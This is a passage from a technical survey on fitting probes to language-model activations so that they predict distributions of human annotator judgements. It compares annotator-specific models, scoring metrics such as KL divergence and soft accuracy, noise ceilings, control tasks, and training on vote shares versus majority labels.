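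The advantage of shared layers disappears when the activations are frozen. In a fine-tuned network, each annotator's labels improve the layers that all the heads use. If those layers are frozen, the total loss splits into one independent part per annotator, and training the heads together gives the same probes as training them separately. A probe can therefore share information between annotators only through its own parameters, as the threshold and deviation probes do.

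Each head also needs many labels from its annotator. On a second dataset, Reddit posts labelled for six emotions by 82 people, the multi-head network beat the majority-label classifier on only two emotions. Some annotators had no positive examples for at least one emotion. After Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues dropped annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, the network did better than the classifier on four of the six, though the ranges of scores still overlapped.

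The hate speech results also give little reason to use separate heads just to find contested posts. The variance of the heads' predictions tracked human disagreement better than the majority-label classifier's confidence did, but a single model trained directly to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well as the heads' variance. Annotator-specific models are most useful for finding out who disagrees and about what.

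Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), in *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation*, compared five designs, all fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, on judgements of arguments. Five people judged how concrete German arguments were, and five judged whether the conclusions of English arguments were valid and novel. Two of the designs combined a representation of the text with a learned vector for the annotator, as a recommender system combines films and viewers. The scores are F1 on individual labels, averaged over annotators.

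| Design | Concreteness | Validity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, majority labels | 53.8 | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| Shared network, separate heads | 50.8 | 53.8 | 47.0 |
| Shared network plus annotator vectors | 57.8 | 66.0 | 62.0 |
| Separate networks plus annotator vectors | 57.8 | 62.1 | 57.0 |
| Separate models | 54.6 | 44.0 | 41.8 |

Separate models did reasonably well on concreteness, where every annotator had 788 training labels. They did worst on validity and novelty, where the least active annotator had fewer than 90.

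The shared network with annotator vectors scored highest, but it predicted nearly the same label for all five people on each argument. Most of its advantage must therefore come from predicting labels that suited more of the annotators, rather than from capturing their differences. The separate networks with annotator vectors produced more varied predictions. In one example, "bike lane blocked by cars", they were the only design to come close to the actual spread of labels. F1 converts each probability into a single answer, so it can miss such differences. This is a good reason to compare probes by the likelihood of individual votes.

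Separate models can also be a poor way to predict vote shares. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large on four tasks, including hate speech and irony. In all eight comparisons, a single model trained on pooled soft labels was closer to the human distribution than an ensemble of annotator-specific classifiers. On the hate speech posts, the RoBERTa versions had divergences of 0.05 for the pooled model and 0.26 for the ensemble. The comparison gave the pooled model an advantage, because only that model was trained on the target distributions, which were computed by applying a softmax to the votes. But separate classifiers are not trained to make their combined output match the distribution.

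### Inferring an annotator's policy

A probe's direction is hard to interpret, so even a reliable difference between two annotators' probes doesn't show what they disagree about. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues replaced the activation with a list of readable features, such as whether a text mentions ammunition. For one dataset of chatbot responses they used 483 features, about ten of which appeared in a typical text. They then fitted a small model to each annotator's safe-or-unsafe labels. The models were of two types. One was a logistic regression with no negative weights, so a feature could only raise the predicted chance that a response was unsafe. The other was a set of rules, any one of which was enough to label a response unsafe.

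On this dataset, the logistic regressions predicted 73% to 82% of the labels given by five language models acting as annotators. To test the method on a two-camp case with a known answer, Oesterling and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The features found only in the first fitted model concerned drugs, and those found only in the second concerned weapons.

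They then studied 123 people who had each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. Some annotators had apparently misunderstood the instructions, because their rules depended on what the user had said, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's response. Others marked a response unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful remark. The guidelines left that open, so this was a real difference in standards. Separate probes would have shown both groups as different directions, without indicating that the first group called for clearer instructions and the second for a policy decision.

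Different rules don't always mean different judgements. Oesterling and colleagues found that rules unique to one demographic group were sometimes just another way of describing texts that both groups considered unsafe. With 350 ratings per person and many overlapping features, several sets of rules can fit equally well. The features were fixed descriptions of the text, produced with other AI models, so the results are about the annotators, not the activations of a network being studied.

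### People with few votes or none

None of these studies fitted annotator-specific probes to the intermediate activations of a frozen language model. The closest, *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026), trained small networks on text embeddings from pretrained encoders and appears to have left the encoders unchanged. Its hate speech data, a subset of Kennedy and colleagues' corpus, had about ten training labels from each of 2,315 annotators.

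Separate heads reached an F1 of 0.61 on individual labels, compared with 0.42 for a model trained on majority labels. A network that turned each person's demographic profile into a learned vector reached 0.73. During training, an additional loss pulled two people's vectors together when they gave a text the same label and pushed them apart when they didn't. On a toxicity dataset, the separate heads scored 0.54, the majority-label model 0.49, and the demographic network 0.65.

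Zhang and Çöltekin attribute the improvement to combining many demographic attributes. But a profile that includes age, education, politics, race, gender, sexuality and parenthood may fit only one or two annotators, so the improvement could also come partly from the vector identifying individuals. The five models they compared did not include a shared classifier with one threshold per person, which would have shown how much could be gained without demographics.

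An annotator who joins later has no threshold or deviation yet. Research on personalised chatbots offers a solution to the same problem, which arises there when predicting which of several responses a new user will prefer. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns a large set of shared parameters from many users and a much smaller vector for each individual. *LoRe* (2025) likewise keeps its shared components fixed for a new user and estimates only how to mix them, and *FaST* (2025) learns only the weights on frozen features.

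For a deviation probe, this means keeping w and U fixed and fitting three numbers, the two in c_a and the threshold. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) points out that this step is plain logistic regression, which avoids the instability of learning the shared features. It also chooses each new question for the user based on what the model is still uncertain about. An analyst could do the same by asking a new annotator to label comments like C and F, on which the known camps disagree.

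If many annotators cast only a few votes each, another option is to group them. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often they agree. But two annotators whose probes share a direction will still often disagree if their thresholds are far apart, so these clusters can mix differences in threshold with differences in concept. Fitting the thresholds first and then clustering annotators by their remaining disagreement would avoid this.

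For someone who hasn't labelled any examples, the only personal information available may be demographic, and it is a weak predictor of their labels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, analysed three datasets and found that no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people judging the same text. Agreement rates for pairs of people from the same group and pairs from different groups differed by at most 3.1 percentage points.

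Wang and colleagues also prompted and fine-tuned language models to predict judgements of offensiveness, with and without the annotator's profile. For the fine-tuned models, the profile didn't improve predictions for individuals (F1 was 0.36 without it and 0.35 with it). But the mean squared error of predictions averaged over all of a text's annotators fell from 0.120 to 0.075 when the model also reasoned about how each person's background might affect their judgement. Averaging cancels much of the individual variation that demographics can't explain. A group's average threshold can therefore help estimate how a population will vote, but it is a poor substitute for an individual member's threshold.

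## Scoring a probe against a distribution of judgements

Suppose 100 annotators rate a comment, and 62 choose "not rude", 25 "slightly rude" and 13 "very rude". Probe X predicts shares of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, while probe Y predicts 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Y describes the votes much better, but both probes have the same accuracy, which depends only on whether the most probable answer is the majority label. A useful score has to compare the whole predicted distribution with the votes and allow for sampling error, because another 100 people would vote slightly differently.

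### Why accuracy and calibration error mislead

When opinion is divided, the majority label depends partly on who happened to vote. Nie and colleagues asked a second group of 100 people to label 200 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI. The second group's majority label matched the first group's on 97%, 94% and 86% of the items. On the last part, a probe that reproduced the second group's votes exactly would be only 86% accurate against the first group's majority labels.

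Expected calibration error (ECE) has a more serious problem. It groups predictions by confidence (the probability of the top answer) and compares average confidence with accuracy in each group. Suppose a probe outputs 0.62 for "not rude" on many comments that 62% of annotators found not rude. Its top answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 1, and ECE counts the gap of 0.38 as underconfidence. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) gives this example with the same three shares. Only an output of 1 would close the gap, and that would misrepresent the 38% of annotators who didn't choose "not rude".

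*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on one part of ChaosNLI. An "oracle" that outputs the human vote shares for every item had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's scores by one constant, reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03. However, its average distance from the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and it matched the vote shares almost exactly on fewer items than before.

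### Measures for a single comment

In these formulas, p_k is the share of annotators who chose answer k, and q_k is the probe's prediction of that share. P_k and Q_k are the cumulative shares, the sums of p and q over answer k and every answer below it on the scale. A dataset's score is the average over its comments.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Probe X | Probe Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
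| KL divergence | Σ p_k ln(p_k/q_k) | How much worse does the probe predict individual votes than the true shares would? | 0.278 | 0.020 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, in bits | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2 | How much does one answer reveal about whether it came from the annotators or the probe? | 0.082 | 0.008 |
| Soft Brier score | Σ (q_k − p_k)² | How large are the squared errors in the shares? | 0.121 | 0.008 |
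| Soft accuracy | Σ min(p_k, q_k) | What fraction of the votes does the prediction get right? | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Ordered distance | Σ abs(Q_k − P_k) | How far along the scale would the votes have to move? | 0.38 | 0.09 |

A perfect prediction has a soft accuracy of 1 and scores 0 on the other four measures.

The KL divergence is sensitive to answers to which the probe gives low probability. For X, the three terms are −0.231, 0.318 and 0.191, so the whole penalty comes from the two minority answers. If a probe gives zero probability to an answer that even one person chose, its KL divergence is infinite. In Nie and colleagues' tests, BERT-base had a KL divergence of 3.80 on one part of ChaosNLI, compared with 0.41 for treating all answers as equally likely. On the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, both scored 0.32.

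KL divergence also penalises errors of the same size differently depending on their direction. For comment D, with a vote share of 0.73, outputs of 0.53 and 0.93 are both 20 points off, but the first gives a divergence of 0.084 and the second 0.188. Xu and Jurgens report that cross-entropy, and to a lesser extent divergences, have been criticised for being asymmetric and penalising errors unfairly. The organisers of a competition on predicting disagreement therefore stopped using cross-entropy. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its replacement for unordered answers, the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute errors in the shares. Still, a larger penalty for overconfidence is reasonable if the probe's output will be used as a probability.

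Soft accuracy is easier to explain, since a value of 0.72 means that the probe assigns 72% of the votes to the right labels. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) adapted it from research on satellite images, where one patch can contain both land and water. One minus soft accuracy is the total variation distance, which Baan and colleagues call the human distribution calibration error (DistCE). The Manhattan distance is twice the total variation distance, so all three measures carry the same information.

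All three can reward overconfidence when each comment has few votes. Suppose five annotators judge comment E, which 88% of people find rude. Slightly more than half of such panels are unanimous, so an output of 1 has an expected soft accuracy of 0.880, while the correct output of 0.88 has 0.873. Baan and colleagues describe their distance as a proper scoring rule, meaning that predicting the true shares gets the best expected score, but this example shows that it is not one with small panels. Cross-entropy and the soft Brier score remain proper. With few votes, their expected values change only by an amount that is the same for every prediction, so the best output is still 0.88. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports both the soft Brier score and the Manhattan distance.

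Rating scales need a measure that takes the order of the answers into account. If everyone finds a comment "not rude", predictions of "slightly rude" and "very rude" both have a soft accuracy of 0, although the second is further off. The ordered distance, usually called the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains it as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. Leonardelli and colleagues use it for sarcasm ratings from 1 to 6. The formula assumes that neighbouring ratings are equally far apart.

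### Why the Jensen–Shannon score looks better than it should

Researchers often report one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so that a higher score is better. X scores 0.918 on this measure, although it misplaces 28% of the votes. Kurniawan and colleagues prove that soft accuracy can never exceed one minus the divergence.

The proof uses a guessing game in which a fair coin decides whether an answer is drawn from the annotators' distribution or the probe's, and a player who sees only the answer guesses which. The player does best by choosing the distribution that gives the answer the higher probability. The chance of an error is then half the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities, ½ Σ min(p_k, q_k), which is half the soft accuracy.

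The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the number of bits that the answer reveals about the coin, so one minus the divergence is the player's remaining uncertainty. If the player's chance of error after a given answer is r, which is at most ½, the remaining uncertainty is at least 2r bits. Averaging over the answers gives

soft accuracy ≤ 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence

Soft accuracy and the Jensen–Shannon score are equal when the distributions are identical or have no answers in common, but otherwise they can differ widely. In an example from Kurniawan and colleagues, the votes split 50–50 and the prediction is 20–80, which gives a soft accuracy of 0.70 and a Jensen–Shannon score of 0.93. For small errors, the divergence grows with the square of the error, so mediocre and good probes can both score above 0.9. The score's absolute value is therefore misleading, but it can still rank probes sensibly,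 since its correlation with soft accuracy was above 0.9 on simulated data.

### Measures for a set of comments

Distributional calibration error is a version of ECE that uses vote shares instead of majority labels. As Kohli defines it, the analyst takes one answer at a time, groups comments by the probability the probe gave to that answer, and compares the average prediction in each group with the average vote share. The error is the average gap over groups and answers. It shows, for example, whether answers that the probe rates at 0.30 receive 30% of the votes on average. Baan and colleagues' DistCE is a different measure, which compares the probe's distribution with the annotators' distribution for each comment.

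Like ordinary calibration error, this measure can be zero for a probe that treats all comments alike, here by giving each one the average distribution. Kohli therefore also splits the soft Brier score into parts:

soft Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variance of the vote shares

The calibration error here is squared, and the equation is approximate when predictions vary within a group. Resolution measures how far the groups' average vote shares differ from the overall average, and is zero for a probe that gives every comment the same prediction. Kohli calls the last term irreducible, but a perfect probe's resolution would equal that term, making the soft Brier score zero.

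Entropy correlation is the ordinary correlation, across comments, between the entropy of the predicted distribution and that of the votes. It measures how well the probe identifies the comments that divide people, but it ignores which answer people prefer. On the five comments A to E, a probe that predicted the exact opposite of every vote share would have an entropy correlation of 1. The metric is also insensitive to some overconfidence. Doubling the weights of the ideal probe only lowers it from 1 to 0.97, although the average KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.086. Entropy correlation should therefore only be used alongside a measure of distance. Baan and colleagues also use the difference between the two entropies for each comment. For X it is −0.52, which shows overconfidence, and for Y it is 0.04.

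Kurniawan and colleagues tested which measures agree with expert opinion, as part of a comparison of 14 training methods. Eighteen practising lawyers read descriptions of legal problems, each with two models' predicted distributions over areas of law, and chose the more accurate prediction. Their choices, about 1,200 in total, produced a ranking of the methods. The table shows how strongly each measure's scores correlated with this ranking.

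| Measure | RoBERTa | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 against majority labels | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Soft micro F1, which equals soft accuracy when each item has one label | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| One minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

None of the Llama correlations was statistically significant, so the ranking of measures for Llama is uncertain. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that entropy correlation is a poor measure. However, entropy correlation concerns differences between texts, which the judgements can't reveal because the lawyers judged one text at a time. The results support soft accuracy and the Jensen–Shannon score as measures of distance, but provide little evidence about how to measure whether a probe can find contested items.

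### The score of a perfect probe

Even a probe that knew the true shares in the population would not match a finite panel exactly. If N annotators choose among K answers, the expected KL divergence of their votes from the true shares is roughly

(K − 1)/(2N)

This follows from a standard result in statistics. For a perfect prediction, 2N times the KL divergence approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of K − 1.

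| Annotators per comment | Floor with two answers | Floor with three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

Probe Y's divergence of 0.020 is only twice the floor for 100 annotators and three answers. A perfect probe would score at least that badly on about 13% of comments, so this one comment provides little evidence that Y is wrong. A perfect probe would almost never have a divergence as large as X's 0.278.

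Sampling error adds the same amount, the floor, to an imperfect probe's expected divergence. Kohli's results allow a rough check. A language model fine-tuned on ChaosNLI's vote shares had a KL divergence of 0.136 from the votes of 100 annotators. Subtracting the floor for 100 annotators (0.010) and adding the floor for 20 (0.050) gives a predicted divergence of 0.176 for 20 annotators. When Kohli retrained the model on 80 annotators and scored it against the other 20, the divergence was 0.171. Scores from panels of different sizes are therefore comparable only after subtracting each panel's floor.

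The formula is an approximation and is least reliable for rare answers and very small panels. *Monte Carlo convergence of rival samplers* (2013) rejects it for precise work because it gives the same value for any two distributions with the same number of non-empty categories, however uneven they are.

Entropy is even harder to measure with few votes. Kohli found that entropies computed from 3, 10 and 20 of the 100 annotators correlated with those from all 100 at 0.44, 0.74 and 0.85, respectively. A probe that exactly reproduced the entropies from all 100 annotators would therefore have a correlation of only 0.44 if it were tested against three votes per item.

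### Agreement between groups of people

An analyst can also estimate the limit from the data by comparing two groups of annotators. Nie and colleagues found KL divergences of about 0.04 between two groups of 100. Sampling error in both groups would explain about 0.02 of this on the parts of the data with three possible answers and 0.01 on the part with two. The rest may come from real differences between the groups or from how the calculation handled answers that nobody chose.

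A probe can agree with either group more closely than the groups agree with each other, because both groups' votes contain sampling error and a probe's predictions need not. If the groups come from the same population, a perfect probe's expected divergence from either one is about half the divergence between them. A probe that beats this "human performance" may therefore be good at averaging many people's opinions without being better than people at judging rudeness.

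For correlations, the usual correction starts from split-half agreement. The analyst randomly divides each comment's annotators into two halves, calculates the vote share in each half, and finds the correlation r between the two shares across comments. The reliability of the full panel is then 2r/(1 + r), and its square root is the highest correlation a perfect probe can be expected to reach. For comments A to E, this limit is about 0.84 with five annotators and 0.99 with 100.

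*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies this method to ratings of how safe places look in images. The correlation between halves averaged 0.356 over 2,000 random splits, which gives a reliability of 0.525. The square root of that is 0.72, although the paper reports a limit of 0.737. Its model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.26, so noise in the ratings explains only part of the shortfall. According to the paper, such a limit applies only to the population that supplied the ratings.

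Baan and colleagues used a third method, drawing 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treating the resulting shares as the predictions of a realistic best-case classifier. Two such classifiers had nearly identical distributions of errors, while RoBERTa made large errors much more often. Because the 20 votes were among the 100 used for scoring, this method understates the best-case error. With separate voters, the typical error would be about 22% larger.

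With very few annotators, the limit becomes uncertain. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studied GoEmotions, a dataset of texts with about 3.4 annotators each. The estimated share of a classifier's error that no classifier could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%, which is impossible, depending on the method. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable. Inoshita estimated the limit from half of each text's annotators and scored the classifier against the other half, so that chance patterns in one set of votes would not affect both the limit and the score.

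### The share of attainable information

A KL divergence of 0.05 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the vote distributions differ between comments. A better summary compares the probe's cross-entropy with two reference points. The first is the cross-entropy of a baseline that predicts the average distribution for every comment. The second is the average entropy of the human votes, which is the lowest cross-entropy a predictor can reach if it sees only the comment and not who is voting.

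share of attainable information = (baseline − probe)/(baseline − human entropy)

For comments A to E, the attainable information is 0.693 − 0.519 = 0.174. The ideal probe scores 1. Doubling its weights lowers the score to 0.51, and multiplying them by five lowers it to −2.7. With a score of −2.7, the probe predicts votes much worse than the baseline does, although it still classifies every comment correctly.

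Small panels distort this score because the entropy of a few votes is too low on average. If five annotators judged each of the five comments, the average entropy of their votes would be about 0.403 instead of 0.519, and a perfect probe would appear to capture only 60% of the attainable information. Adding the correction (K − 1)/(2N), here 0.1, to the human entropy raises the perfect probe's score to 92%. With 100 annotators, the correction is only 0.005.

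### Controls

The baseline in this formula, which is also the simplest control, predicts the average label distribution of the training comments for every test comment. LeWiDi-2025 included a similar baseline that predicted the most frequent distribution in the training set. The average is a stronger baseline than equal probabilities when most comments are harmless. If 95% of all votes are "not rude", a probe can have a high soft accuracy without distinguishing between comments.

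A second control uses only features of the text, such as length, topic and the number of swear words. The analyst fits the same kind of regression separately to these features and to the activations, choosing each penalty on the development set. If the text features predict the votes equally well, the probe's success is no evidence that the network computes anything about rudeness beyond those features. A third regression on the text features and activations together shows how much the activations add. Even a clear improvement shows only that the activations carry information about the votes, not that the model uses it.

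Kohli recommends label smoothing as a control for checking whether collecting many votes is worth the cost. Label smoothing turns each majority label into a soft one by giving it a weight of 1 − α and dividing the remaining α equally among all K answers, including the majority answer. With three answers and α = 0.3, every comment's target is 0.8 for the majority answer and 0.1 for each of the others. If a probe trained on these targets scores as well as one trained on the vote shares, the extra votes brought no benefit on that measure.

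As a last control, the analyst randomly shuffles the distributions across comments, so that each comment receives the full distribution of another, and trains a new probe on the result. This keeps the average distribution and the mix of clear and contested comments, but breaks the link between each comment's distribution and its activations. On new comments, the shuffled probe should do no better than predicting the average distribution every time. If it does, information about the test set has probably leaked into training, for example because the analyst chose the layer using test comments.

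*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeated such a shuffle ten times and averaged the results. For numerical targets, it reports one minus the ratio of the probe's error to the shuffled probe's error. The same formula works for vote shares, with KL divergence as the error. However, a weakly penalised probe can overfit the shuffled data badly, which makes the real probe look good by comparison. The average distribution therefore remains the stricter baseline.

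Shuffling is related to the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn the control task only by memorising which part of speech each word was assigned. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

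| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on the control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was barely more accurate, and it could memorise random labels almost as well as it learned real ones. Selectivity can also change which layer ranks higher. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

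Hewitt and Liang's control can test memorisation because the same words appear in the training and test data. Most comments appear only once, so shuffling their vote shares doesn't test memorisation in the same way. A closer equivalent would assign each topic a random distribution and give it to every comment on that topic, so that a probe could succeed by recognising the topic.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both types of control. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a model's chain of reasoning will work when copied into another computation. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper measures performance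 by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. All 50 probes at the layers studied scored higher than the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

For a rudeness probe, an analyst could shuffle vote distributions only among comments of similar length on the same topic. A probe that had learned only that political threads are ruder than gardening threads would do no better than this control.

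Low selectivity has more than one explanation. Barez and colleagues say it leaves open whether a probe relied on spurious features. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can't contain the answers to a random task. Its probe reached 74.5% on random parts of speech, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. If activations identify each word, a probe can easily learn a random label for each word. The same could happen with random labels for each topic, so analysts should report the control task's score alongside selectivity.

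## What training on distributions gains over majority votes

In almost every direct comparison, classifiers trained on label distributions match human votes better than classifiers trained on majority labels, usually with about the same accuracy. It is less clear how much a concept probe would benefit, because most of the experiments retrain an entire network, whereas training a probe leaves the network's activations unchanged.

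### Small classifiers on frozen embeddings

Singh and colleagues ran the experiment most like probing. They used two unmodified pretrained networks (OpenAI's Text Embeddings 3 Large for texts and DINOv2 Small for images) to turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the whole text or image. They then trained a small classifier on the embeddings with either majority labels or label distributions, choosing the best training settings for each from the same list. The table shows averages over ten training runs, with the figure for majority labels first in each pair and the figure for label distributions second.

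| Dataset | Votes per item | KL divergence | Entropy correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 0.367 → 0.319 | 0.130 → 0.284 | 51.8% → 55.3% |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 0.430 → 0.361 | 0.232 → 0.286 | 52.0% → 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10H (1,103 images, many of them contested) | 50 | 0.596 → 0.406 | 0.353 → 0.493 | 78.5% → 78.1% |

The KL divergence fell by 13%, 16% and 32%. These figures average 20%, although the paper's abstract gives 32%. Accuracy rose on ChaosNLI and didn't change significantly on the other two datasets. Classifiers trained on majority labels began to overfit earlier.

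The gain on POPQUORN may be larger than it looks. With five possible answers and 6.7 votes per text, even a perfect classifier would have a divergence of about 0.30 from the test votes. This approximation is poor for so few votes, but if the true minimum is near 0.30, most of the remaining divergence is noise in the test votes, and training on label distributions removed about half of the avoidable error.

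On ChaosNLI the floor is 0.01, and giving all three answers equal probability would score about 0.45, so both classifiers were much closer to guessing than to a perfect score. Kohli fine-tuned a network on the same dataset and reached 0.226 with majority labels alone. The embeddings probably limited Singh and colleagues' results more than the labels did. An analyst whose probe matches the votes poorly may also gain more from trying another layer or model than from changing the labels.

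Unlike concept probes, these classifiers had two layers, so they didn't have a single direction w, and they used final embeddings instead of a language model's middle layers. Cheng and colleagues' linear classifiers on a frozen image network are closer to probes in form, and they also predicted votes better when trained on all the votes.

Singh and colleagues also didn't rescale the outputs of the majority-label classifiers, so some of the improvement in KL divergence could come from less extreme outputs rather than better predictions of which items divide people.

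### Real votes against label smoothing

Label smoothing, which spreads a fixed fraction α of each majority label equally over all the answers, makes outputs less extreme without any extra votes. Kohli tested whether 100 real votes per item achieve more than this. The model was DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters and was already trained on other language inference datasets. Kohli fine-tuned it on 2,179 items from ChaosNLI and tested it on 467 others, averaging the results over five runs. The table also shows the KL divergence separately for the thirds of the test items with the least, middle and most disagreement.

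| Training target | KL, all items | KL, least contested | KL, middle | KL, most contested | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.226 | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 | 0.446 |
| Label distributions | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 | 0.643 |

Training with heavy smoothing matched the votes on the most contested items slightly better than training on label distributions did, but its error on the clearest items was more than twice as large. The entropy correlation stayed between 0.446 and 0.489 across five values of α, about the same as with majority labels. Smoothing gives every item the same uncertainty, so it can't help a network learn which items people disagree about.

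Kohli also applied temperature scaling, after which the best smoothed network had a KL divergence of 0.161 and the network trained on distributions had 0.127. Majority labels gave 0.226, so about two-thirds of the total improvement was possible without votes on the training items, although choosing the scaling constant required votes on a separate set. The entropy correlations after scaling were 0.494 for the smoothed network and 0.654 for the network trained on distributions, so almost all of the gain in correlation depended on the training votes.

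The soft Brier score also improved, by 0.039, when Kohli replaced majority labels with distributions. Better calibration accounts for 0.028 of this and better resolution for 0.011.

For a linear yes-or-no probe, temperature scaling changes only the scale of w, so ranking comments better requires changing the direction of w. Kohli's results suggest that training on votes can improve the ranking, but fine-tuning also changed the network's activations. The ranking might improve less for a probe on a frozen network.

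The advantage over smoothing was larger in RoBERTa-large, where the entropy correlation was 0.615 with label distributions and at most 0.366 with smoothing. It also held when Kohli trained DeBERTa on 80 of the 100 annotators and scored it against the other 20. The entropy correlation was then 0.577 with label distributions, 0.425 with majority labels and 0.417 with the best smoothing. Noise in the 20 test votes can explain the drop from 0.643 to 0.577, because entropies based on 20 votes have a correlation of 0.85 with those based on all 100, and multiplying 0.643 by 0.85 gives an expected correlation of about 0.55.

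Two other studies from 2026 differ on how much label distributions help with contested items. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit ones, and majority voting tended to label these as containing no such argument. When trained on distributions, the classifier found 70.6% of the implicit cases, up from 60.8%. But the training objective changed along with the labels, and the paper describes the results as preliminary.

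The gain was much smaller in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments. Networks trained on label distributions ranked contested comments only slightly above unanimous ones. Their AUROC for this ranking was 0.01 to 0.08 higher than that of a baseline using only word frequencies. The study suggests training a separate classifier to predict disagreement.

### How many votes capture the gain

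Kohli also repeated the training with random subsets of each ChaosNLI item's 100 votes. A second version of the experiment used the larger part of DICES, which has 990 chatbot conversations, each rated safe or unsafe by at least 58 people. The table shows what percentage of the total improvement over majority labels was achieved by training with each number of votes. The total is the improvement with all 100 votes for ChaosNLI and with 58 votes for DICES.

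| Votes per training item | ChaosNLI, KL | ChaosNLI, entropy correlation | DICES, KL | DICES, entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Ten votes per item give nearly all of the improvement in KL divergence, while the entropy correlation on ChaosNLI requires 20 to 50 votes. Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes estimate well, whereas entropy also depends on the shares of the less popular answers.

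This can't be the full explanation. DICES has only two answers, so the share of one determines the share of the other, yet with three votes the gap between the two measures is almost as large as on ChaosNLI (28 points against 30). A simpler explanation fits both datasets. A few noisy votes per item are probably enough to stop a network from being overconfident in general, which accounts for most of the KL gain, but learning which items are contested requires more precise targets.

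On DICES, the KL divergence fell from 0.323 with majority labels to 0.082 with three votes per conversation and 0.054 with 58. This result is the closest to a concept like rudeness, but Kohli didn't test label smoothing on this dataset. The majority label was "unsafe" for 83.5% of the conversations, so a network could have improved its score a lot just by predicting a moderate share of "unsafe" votes for every conversation.

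Pseudo-counts, which are imaginary votes added to each answer, can replace some of the real votes. With ten real votes per item, adding a third of a vote to each of ChaosNLI's three answers lowered the KL divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, almost the same as with 100 real votes (0.136). But with only three real votes, adding a whole vote to each answer raised the divergence from 0.160 to 0.209.

These figures slightly understate how many votes a project needs, because Kohli always used all the available votes to decide when to stop training, while a project with ten votes per item would have only those ten. The experiment also kept the number of items fixed, so it doesn't show whether it is better to collect 10,000 votes as ten on each of 1,000 comments or two on each of 5,000. More comments with fewer votes each could suit a linear probe with thousands of weights, because errors in individual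 vote shares partly cancel out, but no result here tests this.

### Training on one vote at a time

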